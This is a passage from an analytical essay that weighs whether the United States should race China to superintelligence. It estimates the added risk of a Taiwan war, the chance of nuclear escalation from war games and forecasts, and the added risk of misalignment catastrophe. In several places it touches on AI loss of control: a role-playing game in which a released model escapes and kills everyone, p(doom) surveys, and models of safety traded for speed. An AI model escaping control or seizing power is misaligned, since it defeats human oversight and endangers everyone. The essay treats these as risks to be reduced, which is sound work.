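The other route is chip denial, which weakens the "silicon shield" that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe. There is some evidence that the chip shortage is affecting China. The head of Huawei's cloud business has admitted that China has limited computing power, and DeepSeek had to delay a model because it lacked chips. But export controls and racing are separate policies. A government could race while selling chips to China, as Washington has partly done. A government that slowed its own companies but still wanted to stay ahead would have more reason to keep chips from China. Chip denial therefore adds to Δw only if controls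 would be tighter under racing than under restraint. That seems likely if restraint means a treaty, but doubtful if it means the United States slowing down alone.

### How racing could make war less likely

Better AI could help discourage an attack by giving the United States better weapons and intelligence, but the effect may be modest. In the survey by Aylward and colleagues, some respondents who expected China to attack Taiwan also expected the United States to be the strongest military power at the time. Markus Garlauskas, a former US intelligence officer who commented on the results, inferred that many of them doubt military strength alone would deter Beijing.

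A stronger American commitment to Taiwan can also make an invasion less likely and still raise the chance of a US–China war. Suppose racing makes Taiwan's factories so valuable to Washington that the chance that American forces would defend them against an invasion rises from 50 to 60 percent. Suppose China notices, and the chance of an invasion drops from 20 to 18 percent. The chance of a US–China war over Taiwan then rises from 10 to 10.8 percent.

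Selling chips to China while racing would preserve some of China's incentive to avoid a war over Taiwan, because a war would still cut off its supply. The sales would also help China catch up, so the United States would be giving up some of its lead to lower the risk of war.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains opposing arguments about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when neither side knows what the other can do. A faster and more open race might therefore reduce the danger by shortening that period. Miles Brundage argues that speed increases the danger because it rewards cutting corners and could convince a government that it must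 strike first. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a government that feared theft or attack would have strong reasons to hide its progress. That secrecy would make misunderstanding more likely, even if a faster race left less time for it.

Restraint also carries a risk of war. If the United States slowed down alone and China pulled ahead, Washington would feel the same fear that Beijing would feel if the United States raced. American officials who think a Chinese superintelligence would be intolerable might attack to stop it. This risk is small under a treaty that both countries keep, but it could be serious if the United States let China take the lead.

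### Do the premises for racing imply war?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone with a good reason to race should also expect a high risk of war. According to the paper, the case for racing assumes that superintelligence will give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. It also assumes that governments are rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence would mean. If both assumptions hold, China's government would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have to act before the project was finished, because afterward it could do nothing.

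China could attack without starting an all-out war. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, suggests that China could launch limited strikes or cyberattacks on data centers, chip plants and research facilities. Chinese leaders might hope that the United States, which also wants to avoid nuclear war, would limit its response.

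Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without this danger, but reject all three. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that large uses too much power and too many chips and researchers to stay secret. China might hold off because it expected to win, but it would expect to win only if the race were close, and a close race would leave the United States no time for safety work. The American lead would also disappear if China could steal the research, while preventing theft would give China more reason to attack. They conclude that both countries would be better off if neither built superintelligence, provided each could trust the other to hold back.

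The argument is strongest against people who are nearly certain of both premises. It weakens quickly when the premises become probabilities. Let q be the chance, in Beijing's view, that the American project ends in China's subjugation if China leaves it alone. Let s be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and r the chance that an attack would itself bring an equally bad disaster, such as a large nuclear war. If China waits, the chance of disaster is q. If it attacks, the chance is r + (1 − r)(1 − s)q. Attacking is therefore the smaller risk only when

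r < sq / (1 − (1 − s)q)

Suppose an attack has a 50 percent chance of working. If Beijing is 90 percent sure that the American project means subjugation, it should attack whenever the risk of disaster from doing so is below 82 percent. If it is 20 percent sure, the threshold drops to 11 percent, and if it is 5 percent sure, to under 3 percent. Few governments could attack the United States and be confident that the risk of a large nuclear war was that low. The premises imply war only if China's leaders hold them with great confidence, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick consider it debatable whether those leaders even think AGI is close.

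American behavior can change q. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written about using AI to gain "robust military superiority" and about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet collapse left the United States as the only superpower. A Chinese planner who read that would have reason to raise q. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer of shared benefits and noninterference is meant to lower q, but it would work only if Beijing believed a promise that nobody could enforce once the United States had superintelligence.

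They also treat Chinese ignorance too briefly. The United States could have a reason to race even if China's leaders had never thought about superintelligence, because Chinese companies might reach AGI for commercial reasons and the government might understand its military value only afterward. In that case, racing could be both worthwhile and fairly safe for a time. But an American crash program announced as a way to dominate China is one of the things most likely to end that ignorance.

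China's leaders may hold off on attacking now because their companies are only months behind, but reconsider if an intelligence explosion suddenly widens the gap. They might then have only weeks to organize an attack, and an invasion of Taiwan takes far longer to prepare than a cyberattack or a missile strike. The danger would be greatest if China could see the American lead growing and had time to respond.

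AGI may not give any country a decisive military advantage. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that it will not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one blow, because nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off computer networks. Karl Mueller replies in effect that a false belief can also start a war, because leaders act on what they think a rival is about to achieve. The case for racing would be weakest if Fearon were right but Beijing did not believe him, because the United States would then take on the added risk of war without gaining the military advantage meant to justify it.

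Katzke and Futerman also compare a race with restraint by both countries. By their reasoning, if the United States stopped while China kept going, the United States would have a reason to attack China. Their argument therefore supports a treaty much more strongly than it supports a unilateral slowdown.

An easy mistake with the formula is to choose the value gap and the added risk of war separately, when both depend on how decisive a military advantage AGI brings. The more decisive the advantage, the more it matters who comes first, and the more reason the losing side has to fight. Someone who uses a high value gap because China would dominate the world with AGI should not also assume that China would do nothing while the United States gained the same power. Supporters of racing who expect AGI to bring mainly economic and political influence can consistently put the added risk of war near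 zero, but they should also use a smaller value gap.

### Forecasts and games that include AI

No forecast seems to estimate Δw directly by comparing the chance of war if the United States races with the chance if it holds back. The conditional question on Metaculus has the same form, and it shows how easily such a forecast could be misread. Its users put the chance of invasion at 10 percent if China renounces force and 41 percent if it does not, but the promise alone would not remove 31 points of risk, because a Chinese government willing to make it would probably already be less inclined to invade. Similarly, a United States that chose to race might already be on worse terms with China, and comparing the two cases would then count the effect of that hostility as an effect of racing.

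Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams represent countries and companies, is the nearest thing to a war game about the AI race. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Neither side spent anything on safety that turn. The game ended in 2027, when one team released a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped and killed everyone.

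Katzke and Futerman support their argument with other sessions of the game, in which teams regularly start a military conflict when they fall behind. The exercise shows that intelligent people can find reasons to attack when they expect a rival to win, but it is weak evidence of how often real governments would. The designers built the rules on their belief that very powerful AI is coming soon and is probably dangerous. The odds of invasion rose in Paris because the moderator thought they should. Players also risk nothing by starting a war. To measure the added risk, the organizers would have to compare many games in which the United States held back with games in which it raced, and much of the result would still depend on the rules.

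The US government has also run exercises, though the details are classified. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 officials began planning for AGI in the White House Situation Room, partly by playing possible American and Chinese moves against each other.

### A range for the added risk

Without a direct forecast, the added risk has to be estimated by judging each route. The table gives three sets of estimates, as percentage-point changes in the chance of a US–China war over the five years. All three assume a 20 percent chance of invasion under restraint and a 50 percent chance that the United States would join the war if China invaded.

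| Effect of racing | Favorable to racing | Middle | Unfavorable to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China attacks to prevent a decisive American advantage | 0 | +2.5 | +12.5 |
| Tighter chip denial makes an invasion more attractive | 0 | +1 | +2.5 |
| Stronger deterrence makes an invasion less attractive | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| China takes no lead that the US might attack to stop | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Added risk of war** | **−4** | **+2** | **+15** |

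The middle estimate for a preventive attack assumes a 25 percent chance that racing, but not restraint, would convince Beijing that a decisive American advantage was near, and a 10 percent chance that this belief would lead to war with the United States. The unfavorable case uses 50 and 25 percent. The favorable case uses 5 and 2 percent, which multiply to 0.1 percent.

Chip denial raises the chance of invasion from 20 to 22 percent in the middle case and to 25 percent in the unfavorable case. It has no effect in the favorable case, which assumes that export controls would be the same under both policies. Deterrence lowers the chance of invasion to 18 percent in the middle case and 16 percent in the favorable case. In the unfavorable case, it has no net effect on the chance of war because a greater American willingness to fight offsets the lower chance of attack. For the last effect, the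 middle case assumes a 10 percent chance that restraint would let China take a threatening lead and a 5 percent chance that the United States would then attack. The favorable case doubles both, and the unfavorable case assumes a working treaty.

These figures are judgments, and the one for a preventive attack matters most. The middle column assumes a 10 percent chance that Beijing would respond to this fear with force. With the rest of the column unchanged, racing would add 7 points to the risk of war if that chance were 30 percent, and would lower the risk by about 0.5 points if it were zero.

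The general forecasts provide a rough check on the top of the range. Suppose the forecasters took AI into account and thought the United States was 80 percent likely to race. Their overall estimate of 12 percent is then 0.8 times the risk under racing plus 0.2 times the risk under restraint. If racing added 15 percentage points, the risk under restraint would have to be zero, which is hard to believe when Taiwan's status has been a possible cause of war for decades. If racing added 5 points, the risk would be 13 percent under racing and 8 percent under restraint, which is plausible. The check fails if the forecasters ignored AI, as many may have, since the questions do not mention it. An added risk of 15 points is possible, but the evidence better fits one between zero and 5 points.

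Where the estimate falls within that range depends on the form of restraint. Racing adds the most risk of war when the alternative is a treaty that both countries keep, because the treaty would remove each side's reason for a preventive attack. If the alternative is an American slowdown that China does not match, racing could well add no risk or even reduce it.

At the illustrative loss from war of 0.048, a 2-point increase in the risk of war is as bad as a 0.1-point increase in the risk of misalignment catastrophe, and a 15-point increase is as bad as a 0.7-point one. Neither would make restraint the better policy in the illustrative case, because racing would have to raise the risk of war by 44 points for war alone to change the verdict. If the loss from war were 0.5 and the other illustrative values stayed the same, racing would still be better with 2 added points of war risk, but restraint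 would be better with 15.

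## The chance that a Taiwan war turns nuclear

The formula multiplies any added risk of war by L, the loss from war. To estimate L, we need the chance of nuclear escalation (n) and how bad a conventional war and a nuclear war would each be. History helps little with either, so we have to rely on forecasts and war games. The only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so in 1945, against an enemy that had none. The Soviet Union and China fought in 1969 without using them, as did India and Pakistan in 1999, but those were limited border conflicts.

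### Forecasts of a nuclear exchange

The most detailed forecast is in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025), a project of the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, and the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization. A panel of twenty specialists and professional forecasters gave a combined estimate of 1.3 percent for the chance of a US–China nuclear exchange before 2030, assuming no major change of policy. In 2024, about 150 experts and forecasters had put it at 1 percent.

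The panel then voted that deploying American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific would raise the risk most. Over two workshops, its members estimated the chance of various crises, the chance that each would lead to such a deployment, and the chance of a nuclear exchange with and without the deployment. Hu and colleagues combined these estimates in a Bayesian network, a model that recalculates the chance of later events when the user assumes that an earlier one has happened. In this model, the chance of an exchange is 3.4 percent with American deployments and 1.1 percent without them.

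The panel estimated an 11 percent chance that China would launch a large military operation against Taiwan by 2030, and a 36 percent chance that such an operation would give it control of the island.

| Chinese operation against Taiwan | Chance of US nuclear deployment | Chance of nuclear exchange before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Fails to win control | 15% | 1.5% |
| Wins control | 38% | 2.0% |

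In this model, a war over Taiwan affects the chance of a nuclear exchange only by making American deployments more likely, so the last figure, 2.0 percent, is not the chance that a Taiwan war turns nuclear. It is an average of the risk with deployments (3.4 percent) and without them (1.1 percent), weighted by the chance of each (0.38 and 0.62). If China conquers Taiwan and the United States deploys no nuclear weapons, the model puts the risk at 1.1 percent, the same as if there had been no war. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they left out other routes to escalation, such as cyberattacks and false alarms, and they offer the results as a way to compare risk factors, not as standalone probabilities. The figures also don't prove that deployments are dangerous in themselves, since Washington would be most likely to send nuclear weapons when a crisis was already severe.

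### From an overall forecast to the chance of escalation

The overall forecast is more useful for estimating n if we divide it by w, the chance of war. Let e be the chance of a nuclear exchange from all causes and t the share of that chance that comes from wars over Taiwan. Then

n = t·e / w

If the United States would join half of the operations that the panel expects, w is 5.5 percent. If wars over Taiwan also account for 60 percent of the nuclear risk, the chance of escalation, n, is 0.6 × 1.3 / 5.5, or 14 percent. It would be 7 percent if Taiwan accounted for 30 percent of the risk, and 24 percent if Taiwan accounted for all of it. With Taiwan's share at 60 percent and the 12 percent chance of war estimated earlier, n is 6.5 percent.

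These results are rough because the questions do not match. The 12 percent figure covers 2027 through 2031, while the nuclear forecast ends with 2029. The panel considered nuclear use between the United States and China, so some members may have left out a Chinese weapon fired at Taiwanese troops, which the formula counts as escalation. Hu and colleagues also combined the forecasts with a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of extreme answers. If one forecaster says 0.1 percent and another says 10 percent, the geometric mean is 1 percent but the ordinary average is about 5 percent. Expected value depends on the ordinary average, so 1.3 percent may be too low for this purpose.

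Another approach is to estimate n directly. In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger multiply a 37 percent chance of invasion within ten years by a 50 percent chance that the United States joins and a 5 percent chance that the war turns nuclear, which gives 0.9 percent. The 5 percent is McGuire's own guess. It is low because nuclear powers have accepted humiliating defeats without using their nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan, and because both sides would have reasons to keep the fighting away from their own territory. It is well above zero because the war could escalate by accident. For example, American forces might aim at anti-ship missiles and destroy nuclear ones, China might then put its nuclear forces on alert, and Washington might mistake the alert for preparation to attack.

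McGuire expects any nuclear war between the two countries to use a large part of their arsenals. Someone who thinks the use of one or a few weapons is more likely should therefore choose an n above 5 percent.

### How far experts disagree

Estimates of 5 to 24 percent make expert opinion look more settled than it is. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China, each with 12 to 14 participants, including forecasters, nuclear specialists and country experts. The participants considered imaginary crises in 2029 in which 25 people had already died, and estimated the chance of each further step: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by America's adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on a US state.

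For one of the China crises, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the last step, a nuclear strike on a US state, differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, the average wait for a strike would be about 11 seconds by one participant's estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Part of this spread comes from multiplication. Giving each of the five steps a 10 percent chance produces 1 in 100,000, and lowering each to 1 percent produces 1 in 10 billion. Estimates of n should differ less, because a US–China war would already have passed the first step and probably the second. But participants also disagreed about how escalation would happen. For every crisis, they named at least five different routes as the most likely. Their field of expertise was unrelated to how likely they thought escalation was, so a more specialized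 panel would not resolve the disagreement. Carnegie advises forecasters to give such probabilities to one significant figure at most, which would make the 14 percent calculated above "about 10 percent".

The participants were more hopeful about what would happen after the first use of a nuclear weapon. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war would most likely end after the adversary used nuclear weapons in the region, and was least likely to reach a US state. This optimism was least common in the China workshop. It partly reflects a broad definition of nuclear use, which included a test or a warning shot in a remote place outside the country's own territory. Participants generally thought the first use would be of this kind.

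### When players used nuclear weapons

War games can suggest when commanders would want to use nuclear weapons, though they cannot measure n. Mark Cancian's *Confronting Armageddon* (2024) describes a game in which China invades Taiwan in 2028. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and MIT ran it 15 times with 85 participants, who acted as military commanders and judged nuclear weapons by their military usefulness.

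In five of the fifteen games, nobody used a nuclear weapon. In two, China only conducted a test or set off weapons high in the atmosphere, producing a pulse that damages electronics. Nuclear use went further in the other eight, and China struck first in seven of those. China's invasion usually began well, but by the third to fifth week it had lost so many ships that it could no longer supply its troops on the island. China's players feared that the capture of tens of thousands of soldiers could bring down the Communist Party, and some gambled on nuclear weapons to avoid it.

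In the eighth game, the United States used nuclear weapons first. Across the games, American and Japanese forces typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week. The American team in this game wrongly concluded that it was losing and fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces, but enough Chinese missiles survived to kill several million Americans.

Three of the eight games ended in attacks on cities that killed hundreds of millions of people. Four ended with China holding part of Taiwan. In the remaining game, the United States responded to a Chinese attack by using a few small weapons against Chinese troops on the island, and both sides accepted a return to the prewar situation.

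Eight games out of 15 is 53 percent, but Cancian warns that this is not the probability of nuclear use in a real war. The players had no president above them, and political leaders would probably restrain their commanders more often than urge them on. Only about a quarter of the players on the Chinese side were China experts, several of whom thought Beijing would find it abhorrent to use nuclear weapons on people it considers compatriots. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the invasion would run into trouble. If China won quickly, it would lose its strongest motive for using nuclear weapons, although the United States might then be tempted to use them.

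The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a defense research center in London, worries about a different route to nuclear war. *Any conflict over Taiwan would risk US-China nuclear escalation, study finds* (Aaj News, 2026) reports that, in a May 2026 assessment, the IISS expects both militaries to attack each other's command and communications networks and finds little public evidence that either understands the limits needed to prevent this. A government that loses contact with its nuclear forces, or loses its warning of incoming missiles, may think a nuclear strike is about to follow. The IISS expects the prospect of nuclear escalation to "loom large" in a major war, which is compatible with almost any value of n.

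In Cancian's games, attacks on command centers and even the sinking of Chinese submarines carrying nuclear missiles never led to nuclear use. The Chinese teams stayed calm because they could still retaliate, but they could see their remaining missiles on a board. A real government whose communications had failed might not know what it had left, so the games are weak evidence against the IISS's concern.

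In another exercise, organized by the Washington research institute CNAS (2023), the Chinese team fired a small nuclear weapon at Guam after American attacks on the mainland. Similar attacks never led to nuclear use in the CSIS–MIT games. The Heritage Foundation (2026) concluded from its own exercise that the United States in particular would face pressure to use nuclear weapons, and that a nuclear war could stay well short of a general exchange. Heritage supports a larger American nuclear arsenal. Matthew Cancian, who helped design the CSIS–MIT games, uses them in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) to argue against one. Both sets of findings support the positions of the people reporting them, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

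### From one weapon at sea to a general exchange

Nuclear escalation could mean a single nuclear weapon fired at a ship or the destruction of a hundred cities, and the losses would be very different. Losses would be heavy even in a conventional war. In CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, an earlier series of 24 war games without nuclear weapons, the United States and its allies lost tens of thousands of service members.

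| Kind of war | Estimated deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Tens of thousands of US and allied service members, plus Chinese losses and civilians | CSIS |
| One nuclear weapon at sea | None if it misses, about 5,000 if it sinks an aircraft carrier | Size of a carrier's crew |
| Nuclear attacks on forces in Taiwan | 80,000 to 350,000 civilians and 6,000 to 38,000 soldiers | Cancian |
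| US nuclear attack on China's nuclear forces | At least 10 million at once in China, and several times as many later | Cancian |
| General exchange | Hundreds of millions | Cancian |
| Any US–China nuclear war | Hundreds of millions to billions | McGuire and Ottinger |

The death counts for a Taiwan war and for attacks on nuclear forces leave out famine. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, and the resulting famine might kill more people than the explosions.

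The one game in which nuclear weapons were first used at sea turned out among the worst, though that might seem the safest kind of first use. China fired about 50 nuclear weapons at an American carrier group, using so many because neither country has nuclear missiles that can home in on a moving ship. The United States responded with conventional strikes on Chinese early-warning systems. China gave the United States 24 hours to yield, received no reply, and attacked American cities. Two of the six games in which China first used nuclear weapons against targets on Taiwan also ended in a general nuclear exchange. A few games cannot establish how often this would happen, but they make it hard to assume that a limited nuclear war would stay limited.

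### Values for the loss from war

The loss from a nuclear war, k_n, is therefore an average over small and large nuclear wars. If x is the chance that the first use grows into a general exchange, then

k_n = (1 − x)·(loss from limited use) + x·(loss from a general exchange)

The table combines this with the earlier formula for L. Its inputs are judgments based on the evidence above.

| | Low | Middle | High |
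|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear escalation, n | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Loss from conventional war, k_c | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Loss from limited nuclear use | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Loss from a general exchange | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Chance that first use becomes a general exchange, x | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Loss from nuclear war, k_n | 0.019 | 0.111 | 0.58 |
| **Loss from war, L** | **0.005** | **0.03** | **0.21** |

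The middle value of n lies between McGuire's 5 percent and the 14 percent calculated from the overall forecast. The low value suits someone who thinks the taboo against using nuclear weapons would almost always hold. The high value suits someone who expects the invasion to fail and China's leaders to fear for their survival, as in the CSIS–MIT games.

The immediate economic damage from a conventional war is a poor measure of the lasting loss. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell 2026) puts the damage at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of the world's annual output, which the world could make up within several years. The end of cooperation between the two countries might do more harm. McGuire and Ottinger estimate that an invasion would add about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of an AI or biological catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which is close to the low value of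 k_c. If m already includes the AI part of this harm, including it here too would count it twice.

If a general exchange killed 500 million people, about 6 percent of the world's population would die. The low value of 0.10 applies if the survivors eventually rebuild. The middle value accounts for famine and worse governments afterward, and the high value applies if civilization never really recovers.

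The illustrative case used 0.3 for the loss from nuclear war, which fits a general nuclear exchange. Averaging in smaller nuclear wars lowers that figure to 0.111, which reduces L from 0.048 to 0.03. More than half of the 0.03 comes from wars that stay conventional, because they are nine times as likely as nuclear ones. In the high case, nuclear wars account for more than four-fifths of the loss.

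Multiplying each L by the earlier estimates of the added risk of war gives L·Δw. The next table shows this product in equivalent percentage points of added misalignment risk.

| Added risk of war, Δw | Low L | Middle L | High L |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 points | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.84 |
| +2 points | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| +15 points | 0.08 | 0.44 | 3.1 |

The war term becomes about 40 times as large when L goes from its low to its high value, but only 7.5 times as large when the added war risk goes from 2 to 15 points. L therefore leaves more room for disagreement about the harm from war than Δw does. In the illustrative case, only the 3.1 in the bottom corner is large enough to reverse the verdict. With 15 added points of war risk, restraint becomes better once L is above about 0.14.

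That corner requires pessimism about both quantities, but fear of an American superintelligence could raise both. If China attacked to prevent one, it would have more reason to use nuclear weapons than in a war over Taiwan alone. Better American AI might also make Chinese missiles easier to find, which might make Beijing want to fire them before it lost them. China is working to reduce that weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* notes a recent missile test that signals a stronger ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

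If racing changes n as well as w, the war term becomes wL under racing minus wL under restraint, instead of L·Δw. Suppose the chance of war is 12 percent under restraint and 14 percent under racing, and the losses from each kind of war keep their middle values. If n is 10 percent under both policies, the war term is 0.06 points. If racing raises n to 20 percent, the term is 0.19 points, about three times as much, and most of the increase comes from wars that would also have happened under restraint.

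## The chance of losing control of AI, and how much racing adds

In the illustrative case, restraint would be the better policy if racing raised the chance of a misalignment catastrophe by 4.6 percentage points. The chance of war would have to rise by 44 points to justify restraint on its own. Many experts have estimated the overall chance of a misalignment catastrophe, but hardly anyone has estimated how much of that risk comes from racing.

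### Estimates of the overall risk

People in the field often give a p(doom), their best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put his at 99 percent or more. These numbers are hard to interpret because, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking everyone the same question.

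The usual reference point is a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Respondents saw different versions of the question, and according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was about 5 percent for all but one version, where it was 10 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports much higher answers to a similar question from an audience at Harvard. It suggests that this is largely because of who chose to attend, though AI also advanced a great deal between the two surveys.

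The newest forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. An older project from the institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger. For *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk over the next five years.

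| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same | Mean 50.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, older project | Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
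| Forecasting Research Institute, older project | Skeptics, mostly skilled forecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts, assuming slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts, assuming rapid progress | The same | Median 10% |
| *Prioritizing risks from AI* | AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm within five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

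None of these figures exactly matches m in the formula. The 2026 forecasts include deaths from people misusing AI and exclude takeovers that leave most people alive. The last row's threshold, a $100 billion loss, is far lower than a permanent loss of control.

The 8-point difference between the two 2026 medians compares two levels of technology, not two policies, so it doesn't estimate the risk that racing adds. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. An American policy could only shift the odds between these scenarios. If racing raised the chance of rapid progress from 50 to 70 percent, the forecasts would imply an added risk of 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the possibility that racing makes rapid progress itself more dangerous.

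A low estimate of the total risk from racing can settle the verdict, because the risk that racing adds cannot exceed that total. With the other inputs from the illustrative case, racing is the better policy if its total risk of misalignment catastrophe is below about 5.1 percent, even if restraint would remove that risk entirely. The skeptics in the table should therefore support racing if they accept those inputs, and so should someone who puts the risk of a race at 5 percent, the median in 2023, though only by a narrow margin. A high estimate is much less decisive.

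### Why a high estimate leaves the verdict open

Extra safety work prevents a catastrophe only if alignment is hard enough to need the work and easy enough for the work to succeed. Dung and co-author Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose, for simplicity, that racing doubles the speed of AI development, which halves the time for safety work at each level of capability. Let x be the chance that the safety work done during a race fails. Suppose restraint allows a second attempt of the same length, with the same chance of failing. The risk is then x under racing and x² under restraint, so racing adds a risk of x − x².

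| Difficulty of alignment | Risk under racing | Risk under restraint | Added risk | Value of racing | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly easy | 2% | 0.04% | 2 points | 0.951 | 0.920 |
| Middling | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 0.485 | 0.690 |
| Nearly hopeless | 98% | 96% | 2 points | 0.019 | 0.036 |

The added risk is highest in the middle, at 25 points, and falls to about 2 points at either end. The last two columns use the other inputs from the illustrative case. Racing wins when alignment is nearly easy. When it is nearly hopeless, restraint wins because lowering the risk by only 2 points nearly doubles the chance that humans keep control. The small-risk rule gets this case wrong because the underlying risk is so large. Restraint's margin here is only 0.017, compared with 0.205 in the middling case. If alignment were completely hopeless, a delay would not help, and the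 form of restraint worth considering would be an agreement not to build AGI at all.

Most people do not know how hard alignment is, so their overall estimate is an average over cases like these. Suppose someone gives the nearly easy case a probability of 70 percent, the middling case 10 percent and the nearly hopeless case 20 percent. They should put the risk under racing at 26 percent and the added risk at 4.3 points, more than half of which comes from the middling case. Someone else might have the same p(doom) of 26 percent because they think x itself is 26 percent. For them, the added risk is 19 points, more than four times as much.

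The second person is probably too optimistic about delay. A failed first attempt is evidence that the problem is hard, so the second attempt is less likely to succeed than the first was. The first person's estimate allows for this. If safety work failed during a race, they would think there was a 75 percent chance that alignment was nearly hopeless.

### What racing changes

Racing most obviously reduces the time available for safety work. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans for reducing the risk of losing control by the political will they require. Strong international cooperation could provide ten years for safety work, and the US government alone might secure one to three. If only the leading company is willing, it could use its lead of two to nine months for this work. With even less support, a small team inside the company would have to work with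 limited computing power. The most ambitious plan resembles the proposal in Axios' *First look* (2026) for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

How much risk racing adds therefore depends on the form of restraint it replaces. Racing gives up far more safety research if the alternative is ten years of joint work than if it is a six-month delay.

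Racing also makes it harder to delay a release. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. A US government committed to racing would presumably be slower to do so. Some respondents thought companies' voluntary decisions would make government action unnecessary, and others took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities already existed. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but a government can keep models from foreigners and still race.

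Secrecy could raise or lower the risk. It prevents outside researchers from finding a model's faults, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that it deprives the public of the information it needs to hold developers to account. Laws and institutions take time to adapt even when everyone can see what is happening. But secrecy also makes it harder for a careless group to steal a powerful model or copy its design.

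A race would probably also reduce the safety research that American and Chinese developers share. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When many groups can act alone, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. The United States could still give away its safety methods while racing, at least those that did not also make AI more capable, so the risk added by reduced sharing is the easiest to avoid.

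### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Developers who understand the danger may still take too few precautions if they fear losing the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n competing teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

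Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity has the same form as the value gap, g, seen from each team's point of view. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to the team, because the difference between 1 and 1 − e matters only if the AI is safe. The team therefore gains ε·s·e/μ. It also loses ε/n, because its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, the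 gain equals the loss, so

s = μ / (e·n)

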